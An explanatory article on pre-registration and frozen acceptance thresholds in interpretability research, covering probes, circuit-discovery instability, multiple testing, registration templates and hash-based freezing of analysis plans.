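# Pre-registration, frozen acceptance thresholds and later secondary analyses in interpretability research

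## What pre-registration is, and what an interpretability study measures

Pre-registration is the practice of writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis, and dating that record, before anyone sees the results. Medicine and psychology have used it for years. Some researchers have adopted it in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks as well as their outputs. They record what they expect to find and what score would count as finding it, freeze that record, and only then run the experiment. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) includes a table of several dozen analyses of how language models handle arithmetic, each with a status ranging from "Pre-registered" to "Post hoc, no rule". The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, and the freeze dates rest on Merin's own account of the commits (saved, timestamped states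 of a code repository).

### What counts as a pre-registration

The Association for Psychological Science's *Preregistration of Research Plans* counts a plan as pre-registered only when it has been date-stamped and locked in an online repository, so a file on a researcher's laptop would not qualify. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, also requires researchers to commit to particular analytic steps without advance knowledge of the outcomes. A study can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, clinical trial registries may record that a trial exists without requiring the protocol for analysing it.

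Nosek and colleagues describe a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. A dated entry stating only that the treatment will improve health would neither prevent nor reveal this, but an analysis plan that named the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for excluding patients would at least reveal it. The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that runs the best-known general registry, the Open Science Framework, wants plans to include enough detail for an interested reader to replicate the methods.

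A registered report adds peer review to pre-registration. A journal sends the plan to referees before the results exist and, if they approve, accepts the paper in principle. Publication then doesn't depend on the results, provided the researchers carry out the method they described. Writers do not always distinguish the two practices. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that it is ambiguous whether "preregistration" includes peer review, and then assumes that it does.

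Pre-registration is meant to separate two kinds of work that use the same tools: confirmatory work, which tests a prediction fixed in advance, and exploratory work, which looks for predictions worth testing. According to the Center for Open Science, someone exploring most wants to avoid missing a real effect (a false negative) and accepts some false leads, while someone running a confirmatory test most wants to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there (a false positive). Neither kind of work is better science, but it is a problem to use the data that suggested a hypothesis as evidence for it. Nosek and colleagues call this circular reasoning, and they think honest people fall into it easily because hindsight makes a result look like something they would have predicted. The Center says that once a researcher starts to change the test, even slightly, the work should count as exploratory.

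Some analyses fall in between. Merin labels an analysis "rule before running" if earlier results prompted it but Merin wrote down the rule for interpreting its result before seeing that result. Merin uses "pilot" for runs that only helped to choose a design.

### From drug trials to machine learning

Medical researchers had worried for decades that trials with disappointing results went unpublished, which made treatments look better in the literature than they were. A 1997 US law led to the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, but it covered only serious and life-threatening diseases and provided no funding or enforcement. Medical journals probably did more to encourage registration. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for failing to reveal trial results that pointed to possible harm from certain antidepressants. Shortly afterwards, the International Committee of Medical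 Journal Editors announced that its journals would refuse unregistered trials, and the rule took effect on 1 July 2005.

Psychologists began registering studies in response to their field's replication crisis, when other laboratories repeated published experiments and many of the findings failed to hold up. One suspected cause, as in medicine, was that null results went unpublished. Another was flexible analysis, in which a researcher could try several tests and report the one that worked, or write the hypothesis after looking at the data.

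Pre-registration came late to machine learning. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) ran a workshop called *The pre-registration experiment* at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Authors submitted a protocol with no results, reviewers judged the argument and the design, and authors ran the experiments after acceptance. This is closer to a registered report than to a plan posted on a registry. The organisers argued that a field that rewards beating the best benchmark score tends to leave out its negative results, so other groups waste time rediscovering them. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers on subjects from video generation to hand-pose estimation. Judging by their titles, hardly any are closely related to interpretability.

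A second workshop followed in December 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues wrote that machine learning researchers still had little experience with pre-registration. The programme included twenty-minute talks on three of the 2020 papers and a panel on how the first round had gone for its authors. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed questions for registration forms covering different kinds of language processing study, and supported registered reports.

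### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) defines *activations* as the intermediate vectors at each layer. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 320 activation vectors, one per token per layer, each typically thousands of numbers long.

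In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every layer adds its output to what it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where the attention term Attn brings in information from other tokens, h′_ℓ is the running sum once that term is in, and the MLP term transforms each position separately. Because the sum accumulates, traces of early words can turn up at much later positions, including words that have no bearing on the answer.

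A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation h by computing Wh + b, where the researcher fits the weights W and offset b on labelled examples. For example, the probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) predict the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the activation at its full stop.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. Merin's results support this view. In one model, a probe trained on prompts that differed in a single word recovered a colour from an irrelevant sentence with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, at the position where researchers usually look for the model's working. A failed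 probe also doesn't show that information is absent. Merin showed that a digit copied from the question was present at that same position in four models, yet ordinary probes there never scored above 0.52, even after training on about 45,000 questions.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate *feature*, something in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. For example, one direction might be active on harmful requests that the model refuses and close to zero elsewhere. Whether an autoencoder learns such a direction depends partly on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good direction for refusal, while those trained on chat-formatted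 text had one.

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that jointly produce a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) together let the model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. If the prompt contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the model predicts "Curie" next.

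With *ablation*, researchers remove a component's contribution while the model runs, often by setting it to zero. If the model stops completing "Curie" when they zero one of the two heads, that head mattered. With *patching*, they replace an activation with one from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters to the difference between the two prompts. The patch gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the answer being a city.

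### Four statistical terms

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. One of Merin's models is looped, meaning it runs its input through the same layers up to four times. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose by 3.0 percentage points between the second loop and the fourth, with an interval from −1.5 to +7.5. The interval includes zero, so the last two loops may not have improved accuracy.

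A *false positive* is a positive test result where no effect exists. Researchers commonly call a result significant at p < .05, which means that data at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A single test of a non-existent effect therefore gives a false positive about one time in twenty, and the risk grows with more tests. If the treatment with five health outcomes does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty outcomes it is 64%. Planning every test in advance does not remove this risk. The Center for Open Science gives the example of a registered study with 100 tests, five of them significant. All five could well be false positives, and a paper that discussed only those five would mislead its readers.

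Interpretability researchers can sometimes measure the false-positive rate directly by building data that they know lacks the effect. Merin generated 420 such artificial data sets to check one test and got no false positives. A later batch of 270, on a different design, produced one.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually raise it by increasing the sample size. A probe whose true accuracy on a yes-or-no question is 58% would beat chance at the 5% level in about one study in six with 50 test prompts, and in nearly six in ten with 200. A negative result from a low-powered test is little evidence that the effect is absent. Merin had such a case. One version of an intervention was tried on five small models that certainly used the value in question and detected it in only three, so that version counted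 as uninformative under the pre-registered rule.

A *held-out set* is data that researchers keep out of the fitting so they can test whether the fitted probe works on new cases. The test is needed because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Researchers choose how much the held-out cases differ from those examples. Merin kept whole question templates together when splitting the data, so the probe was tested on kinds of problem absent from its training. The Center for Open Science recommends a similar split for hypotheses, in which researchers explore one random part of the data and leave the rest untouched until they have a specific prediction to confirm.

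A held-out set gives less protection against inflated scores the more researchers use it. If a researcher scores twelve layers on the set and reports the best one, the reported score is probably too high because the set helped to choose the layer. Merin did this once and flagged it. In that case, it made the ordinary probes look better, which worked against the paper's claim that they were weak.

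### An invented probe study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model represents the truth or falsehood of its input. She writes 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true, fits a probe on 800 and holds out the other 200.

She has to choose which layer to probe, and published studies have done this in different ways. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) examined a wide sweep of layers and then fixed the probe at layer 24 for every training stage it compared. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose each probe's layer by its held-out score on a base model, froze the choice, and applied it to the model under study. She also has to decide whether to read the last token or average over all of them, and whether to include negated statements such as "Lyon is not in Spain", which may well be harder. Finally, she has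 to choose a metric, such as accuracy or the AUC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one.

She also needs a control, since a high score can have uninteresting causes. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists the probe's capacity, the architecture's bias and information already present in the input. She could refit the probe on shuffled labels, run it on an untrained copy of the model, or train a classifier that sees only the words. With 32 layers, two ways of reading the tokens, two sets of prompts, two metrics and three controls, she has 768 possible specifications, each a complete set of analytic choices.

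Say she settles on one of them and the probe scores 71% on the held-out statements, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 77%, while the words-only classifier scores 64%. Whether the probe passes depends on the pass mark, or acceptance threshold. If it only has to beat chance, it passes easily. If its whole interval has to lie above the words-only score, it passes by less than a point. If it has to beat the words-only classifier by ten points, it fails. If she had not written down one of these thresholds beforehand, she could defend any of the three.

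## Why interpretability results need plans fixed in advance

The researcher with the truth probe has 768 specifications to choose from and three pass marks she could defend. Nothing stops her from running dozens of specifications and reporting the best, and she could end up doing so without being dishonest. She might try layer 12, find nothing, decide she should have averaged over the tokens, try again, and stop when the score looks right, with each step seeming reasonable at the time.

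Each additional test raises the risk of at least one false positive. For the treatment with twenty independent health outcomes, the risk was 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With one independent test for each of her 32 layers, it would be about 81%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, because each passes on what it received, so the real figure is probably lower, but she would have to measure it to know by how much.

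The usual remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A researcher running twenty tests would require p < .0025 for each, and the overall chance of a false positive would drop to just under 5%. But the correction depends on the total number of tests, including those she abandoned halfway, and readers of the finished paper usually can't work that number out unless she wrote down every test before running the first.

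### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was common at the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as significant predictors of the emotions in the photographs because it did not correct for the number of tests.

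The paper repeats the exercise on a small scale with a language model. The experiment used BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. It averaged BERT's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then looked for correlations between the main directions of variation at each layer and whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations reached p < .05. The experiment deliberately omitted the correction, which the paper says would remove this result.

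The paper reports that a simple probe on the same network also predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. This result is harder to dismiss because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so words like "awful" probably leave a trace that a probe can find. The score is then genuine, but it would be wrong to report it as something the network had learned. The paper cites similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders that found interpretable-looking features in untrained transformers.

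The paper therefore recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and testing the trained network against it. It reports that, for probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes in standard analyses. An untrained copy was also one of the three controls available to the researcher with the truth probe. If she ran all three before choosing, she could pick the one that was easiest to beat.

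### One model, one task and 7,561 circuits

A trained network has something to explain, but analysts may disagree about what it is. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much analysts' conclusions depend on the settings they choose. The question came from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. Mahale reasoned that a circuit is worth filing only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would file something compatible.

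The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, and the task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Circuit-discovery software scores the connections, or edges, between the model's components and keeps the important ones. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges as Mahale counts them.

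Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation. The options were seven objectives for discovering the circuit, seven ways of ablating an edge, four ways of corrupting the prompt, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt wordings and five random seeds. Only five of the ablation methods use a corrupted prompt, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The registered grid therefore had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. A software error made one of the seven objectives crash every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, and the remaining 7,561 each produced a claim.

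To get from a circuit to a claim, Mahale wrote a fixed program that states which layers the circuit mostly sits in (early, middle or late) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The main outcome was the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give statement c. Suppose ten specifications split into five, three and two. The pairs that agree number 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 out of 10 × 9 = 90 (this counts each pair in both orders), so F = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. Half of the specifications support the commonest statement, and yet two analysts who each picked one at random would disagree more than two times in three.

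In the real data the flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%), which met the registered threshold that the whole interval lie above 20%. For the same model and task, the most common conclusion, reached under 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour sits in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, contradicted this by placing the behaviour in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

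Mahale then looked for a single choice that could explain the disagreement. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other six choices left it above 70%, and fixing the random seed made almost no difference. When the cut-offs between sparse, moderate and distributed were changed, the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%.

Circuit size mattered far more than any of the seven choices. It is not itself a setting, since it results from the threshold rule, and the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Mahale compared them with random circuits of matching sizes:

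| Comparison | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Circuit size held fixed | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Size held fixed and left out of the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Discovered circuits look less stable than random ones in the pooled comparison, but more stable when circuit size is held fixed. Mahale does not treat the pooled result as a finding, because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every component of the model and can produce only one statement. From the fixed-size comparison, Mahale concludes that discovered circuits carry information.

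The results by circuit size are more mixed than either conclusion suggests. The flip rate for discovered circuits ranged from 34% to 58% between 10 and 2,000 edges, but all the discovered circuits with 5,000 edges or more gave the same statement, which lowers the average flip rate to 27%. Discovered circuits were more stable than random ones only up to 200 edges, and were less stable between 500 and 2,000 edges.

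Mahale found that the different circuits were not interchangeable, which matters because their disagreement would be harmless if they did the same job. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts when compared on whether they got each one right, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits were right about equally often, but on different prompts. Some were also not very accurate, scoring as low as 51% at one end of the size range, and a specialist might reply that nobody would report a circuit like that.

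The pool also overrepresents one of the four metrics, comprehensiveness. It almost always yielded a circuit while the others usually didn't, so it supplied 52% of the claims instead of 25%. Mahale saw this imbalance in a small trial run and disclosed it before locking the plan.

The study is itself pre-registered. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026, six days before the date on the paper, and drafted an abstract for each of the two outcomes in advance so that neither could be written up as a surprise. The evidence for that date is Mahale's own tagged commit in a public repository. The paper is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

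If the results hold up, an analyst free to choose among these settings could have supported either of two contradictory accounts, which is an argument for registration. Registering one specification and sticking to it would have been honest, but the result would still have depended on which specification the analyst chose.

### Why circuits vary so much

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability of circuits back to the raw measurements. The importance of an edge e on a prompt x is a difference between two runs of the model,

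S(e) = E[Y(x, M_e(x_corr))] − E[Y(x, M_e(x))],

where Y is a measure of the output, M_e(x) is what the edge carries on the original prompt, and M_e(x_corr) is what it would carry on a corrupted one. Researchers average this score over many prompts and keep the edges that come out on top.

The score depends heavily on the prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated it exactly for GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate the score from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

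They then tested how this noise affects the finished circuit. They drew 100 new data sets by resampling the original prompts with replacement (the bootstrap) and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each. To compare two circuits they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges found in both divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. Fresh prompts from the same generator gave 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. Resampling the old prompts reduced the overlap more than writing new ones did. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, so it behaves like a smaller data set.

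The analyst's settings could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. One group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges whose output differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs, and another produced a circuit of 10 edges whose output differed on 20%. The two circuits were about equally good by that measure, but they shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On the indirect object task, every setting they tried on this model gave a circuit whose output differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs, so some of the instability may come from bad circuits.

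They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable circuits are under the bootstrap, and they tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own results average well below that. However, they tested only one family of discovery methods, and the index treats all edges alike, so a circuit could score low even if its core edges are stable and only peripheral ones change.

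More data would reduce the noise, but there may be a deeper problem that it wouldn't fix. Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, a network may have several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, so when researchers ablate one, another compensates. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the more fundamental of the field's problems and distinguishes it from three others: estimation error, explanations of a form that fits the network poorly, and claims about something other than the quantity measured.

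A frozen plan helps most with estimation error and mismatched claims. It limits how many analyses a researcher can try without reporting them, and it requires her to state beforehand which measurement would support which claim. If several explanations fit the data, the plan can't show which one is correct. It can only assure readers that she didn't choose hers because she found it appealing.

### Cheap reruns and many choices

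Vaccaro (2026) makes the most developed argument for registration in a neighbouring field in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper covers behavioural experiments, in which researchers give language models the kinds of games and judgement tasks that psychologists give to people.

The need to fix a plan in advance depends on how much it costs to run another version of an experiment and how many versions a researcher could defend. Psychologists have many defensible choices, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many they can try. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but a fixed test set and a standard metric leave researchers fewer choices. Experiments on language models are both cheap and flexible, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can change the model,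 the prompt, the sampling temperature (how random the model's output is), the rule for handling refusals and much else.

Vaccaro doesn't discuss interpretability, but much of it seems to belong in the same category. Once a researcher has saved a model's activations, fitting another probe takes very little effort. Mahale's grid gives some idea of how many choices the researcher can defend.

Vaccaro illustrated the problem with a simulation on anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier. It covered 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the estimate moves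 away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all of them showed human-like anchoring, and appear to have run a robustness check.

Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring. Treating each of the five questions as a separate specification also widens the spread, since most researchers would average over several questions. Even so, the design shows how easily a selected result can look general.

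The paper proposes a registration template for such experiments. Researchers would give the exact model version and settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. They would also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they had tried. There is nothing wrong with testing fifteen prompts before settling on one, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected answer. Researchers who plan to test robustness over several models or prompts would list them all in advance and report the results for every one.

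Vaccaro argues that registration has to supply the restraint that cost once did, because cheap reruns make it easier to search for a favorable result and leave no trace of the search in the paper. This answers Horton and colleagues (2023), who doubted that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. The reply makes a convincing case that registration is needed but is less convincing about enforcement, since low costs also let researchers run the experiment first and register it afterwards. The template asks researchers to attest that they haven't started collecting data, but Vaccaro accepts that this doesn't guarantee compliance.

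*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers tested 14 existing models under 11 configurations, then registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026 and committed to repeating it on eligible models that four companies had not yet released. Six such models later came out. The researchers couldn't have seen the results before registering, because the models weren't available to test. Interpretability researchers could use the same design whenever a developer is about to release new weights.

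Vaccaro also considers whether publishing the code would be enough. Others could then check that the reported analysis gives the reported numbers, but they couldn't see the prompts and settings that the researcher tried and dropped, and few reviewers have the time or money to look for them. Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary, a problem that Mahale's results also raise. In response, Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of specifications and a rule for combining the results, much as Mahale did.

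### Who has asked for registration

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for AI evaluations. Their main worry is selective reporting by companies. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, compare it only with weaker rivals, or choose the most flattering metric. They note that recent system cards, which developers publish alongside new models, give very little information about why the developer chose those benchmarks or whether it ran others. They compare developers to drug companies, which had similar reasons to hide poor results before registration rules came in.

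Carro and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0* divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators first settle their goals, design and project plan, then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. At the end, they complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan. The protocol is fairly permissive because it lets evaluators adjust the analysis plan after a preliminary look at the data, when a lot of unintentional searching happens. Its value therefore depends on how fully they report those adjustments. The ten authors include two people at the European Commission's AI Office and one at the Alan Turing Institute, but the paper is a manuscript under review, not a policy of either body.

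*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes pre-registration of an evaluation's design in its framework for what a full report should cover. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, because its tool mostly draws on documents that evaluators have already published.

Official guidance has so far been less demanding. One example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US.

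Its guidance tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they develop or run an evaluation. If they refine the protocol along the way, they should document each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. An evaluator could do all of this in a private file, without a date that anyone else could check.

Other claims of support come from a page seeking funding for *PRML*, a tool for time-stamping evaluation criteria before a run. The tool's developer says there that a January draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. The developer also says that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of AI companies' safety claims, recommends registering evaluation protocols before the results are known.

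The developer also gives two counts suggesting that the practice is rare. A reader could work out the pass/fail rule in only three of 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing programme. In Evaluation Cards' data on 635 benchmarks, the pre-registration field was filled in 0.0% of the time. But an empty field is weak evidence that nobody registered anything, since Reuel and colleagues found documentation for only 10.7% of their fields for the median benchmark.

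Calls for fixing plans in advance are fewer and looser within interpretability and alignment research. Mahale cites Lan and colleagues' *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third that found both partly correct. Lan and colleagues want auditing standards, which could but need not include registration, so that findings can be certified for safety-critical uses. Among alignment researchers, Scher has proposed a registry with a venue for null results, and Turner has collected predictions ahead of interpretability results. Collecting predictions doesn't commit anyone to an analysis, but it lets people check whether a result really surprised them.

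Interpretability researchers seem to be registering their studies more often, though this is an impression from recent papers and not a measured trend. Besides Merin's and Mahale's, one example is *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), on changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The team committed a dated registration before every paid experiment, with the unwelcome outcomes written in, and reports two registered verdicts it would have preferred not to see. Outside interpretability, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of model evaluation, lists 147 logged amendments and four defective launches that were halted.

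## What goes into the frozen record, and how its date is proved

The researcher with the truth probe can rule out 767 of her 768 specifications by writing one down before she runs anything. Any choice she leaves out stays open, so the entries have to be exact. Her plan might look like this:

| Item | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | The exact revision of the weights, with its tokeniser, configuration file and prompt format |
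| Layer and token position | Layer 20, last token |
| Dataset split | 800 statements for fitting and 200 held out, with no city in both |
| Probe recipe | Logistic regression on standardised activations, with the regularisation strength |
| Controls | A classifier that sees only the words |
| Exclusions | Duplicates, and statements whose truth is disputed |
| Seeds | 0 to 4, averaged |
| Primary statistic | Held-out accuracy minus the words-only classifier's accuracy, with a 95% interval |
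| Analysis code | The script that turns activations into that number |
| Pilot history | Layers 12 and 20 tried on 100 other statements, scores attached |

If she used a sparse autoencoder, she would replace the probe recipe with the name of the trained dictionary and a rule for picking features from it. She also needs a pass mark, which the next section covers.

### Choices that can change a result

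Recent studies show how much even the fussy-looking entries matter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear probes that flag harmful prompts. The operator sets a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, then freezes both the probe and the threshold. The developer then updates the underlying model. Shire and Kim measured how often the frozen probe flagged harmless prompts after the update.

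They identify every model by a revision hash, because a developer can change the files behind a name. Even with the right files, software may run the wrong model. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four studies of harnesses, the prompts, settings and answer-reading code around a model. In one model's configuration file, the input and output layers were set to share weights, but the checkpoint contained a separate output layer. Software that followed the configuration would have run a different model under the same name.

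Token position made a large difference to Shire and Kim's results. In their second phase, they averaged activations over the user's message, and two of nine updates at least doubled the share of harmless prompts flagged. When they used activations from only the last position, neither of those two updates doubled the share, and one cut it to half or less. They also chose the layer and regularisation strength afresh for that comparison, so token position may not explain the whole difference.

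A plan can fix a rule for choosing the layer instead of a specific layer number. Shire and Kim tried every second layer with eight regularisation strengths and chose the combination with the highest average held-out AUC. They used only the old model for this, so the choice couldn't favour any particular result on the new one.

Exclusions are easy to get wrong. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model on three public datasets, after removing training examples whose prompt appeared in their evaluation data. They had checked only the prompt field, and in one dataset 763 of their evaluation items appeared elsewhere in the conversations.

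Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, had a similar problem with padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a standard length. Lu measured how a model's attention to earlier tokens falls off with distance, and first reported that a power law fitted best in 15 of 16 attention heads at the median layer. But padding filled an average of 84% of the positions, and once Lu excluded it, a stretched exponential curve fitted best in 12 of the 16.

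The frozen record also needs a rule for choosing random seeds. Xu and Chen computed the seed for each bootstrap from a hash of the data partition, the model and the question pool, which left them only one base number to choose. Shire and Kim used five seeds for each probe but only one training run for each fine-tuned model, so their intervals for those models leave out the variation between runs.

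The primary statistic needs a formula. Shire and Kim's was a ratio of false-positive rates at the frozen threshold,

r = (1/5) Σ_s FPR_after,s / FPR_before,s,

where s runs over the five probe seeds, and they then averaged r over 1,000 random re-partitions of the harmless prompts. In their worst case the average rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Dividing one by the other gives about 15, but the registered kind of average, a mean of ratios, gives 17.4. A plan that promised only "the change in the false-positive rate" would allow either. Choosing AUC as the statistic would have hidden the problem altogether, since it only fell from 0.917 to 0.911.

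Freezing the analysis code helps when the written plan is ambiguous. Xu and Chen recorded hashes for eight code files. Their plan gave a general rule for when a claim fails, followed by two special cases that didn't cover every possibility. One claim failed under the general rule but was inconclusive if only the special cases counted. The frozen code applied the general rule, so they counted the claim as failed. They noticed the conflict only after seeing the results, so without the code readers would have had to trust their account of what they had meant.

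The pilot history lets readers see which predictions were made before the results. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) audited detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as odd molecules. They had already run four of the twelve detectors when they wrote their plan, and they disclose that every criterion came after those results. They had set the thresholds for one criterion, on whether detectors miss changes in a graph's structure, after seeing the four detectors miss such changes. They therefore labelled it post hoc and moved the test to the eight detectors they hadn't yet run.

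### From plan to report

Once the plan is written, the researcher computes a hash of every file she wants to freeze. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. She can list the hashes of her plan, scripts and data splits in one file and hash that file, so that one string covers them all.

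She can publish the hash without giving away the plan, because normally nobody can work back from a hash to the file unless the contents are easy to guess. Xu and Chen uploaded some lists of hashes to an AI service by mistake, and some of the hashed prompts included the correct answer. Anyone who knew the rest of a prompt could have tried each possible answer until the hash matched, so Xu and Chen dropped seven questions from every analysis.

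Next, the researcher deposits the hash, or the plan itself, somewhere that records the date, and waits for confirmation before starting the run. She should save the start time of each job so that readers can check that the deposit came first. A study with several stages may need more than one freeze. In their second study, Xu and Chen first searched for good prompts, then saved the four best in a file and committed its hash before running any test question.

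Before analysing the results, the researcher recomputes the hashes to check that the files she is about to use are the ones she froze. This catches mistakes. Xu and Chen's code halted at this check because a list of questions to exclude was missing from their rented server. They copied the list over, confirmed its hash and reran the step. Readers can repeat the check if the files are public. Lu and Yan have released their plan, so anyone can compare its hash with the registered one.

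The last step is to report every registered entry and every deviation. Shire and Kim list all 137 entries in their registry. Of these, 69 predictions held, 24 failed, 5 were not supported and 3 were refuted. Another 6 were inconclusive, undefined or withdrawn before running, and 30 entries contained no prediction.

How strictly a deviation counts depends on what the plan promised. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to commit a list of hashes covering every prompt before the first replication run. Their code saved each list just before using it, and they didn't commit any of them in time. They disclosed this in advance as a harmless change. After they had read the results, Codex, an AI coding tool, reviewed the study and concluded that, under the study's own rules, any departure from a registered procedure was a deviation and any deviation made all the results descriptive. Xu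 and Chen accepted this and dropped the labels of the five claims out of twelve that had met their criteria. None of the 8,426 numbers in the report changed.

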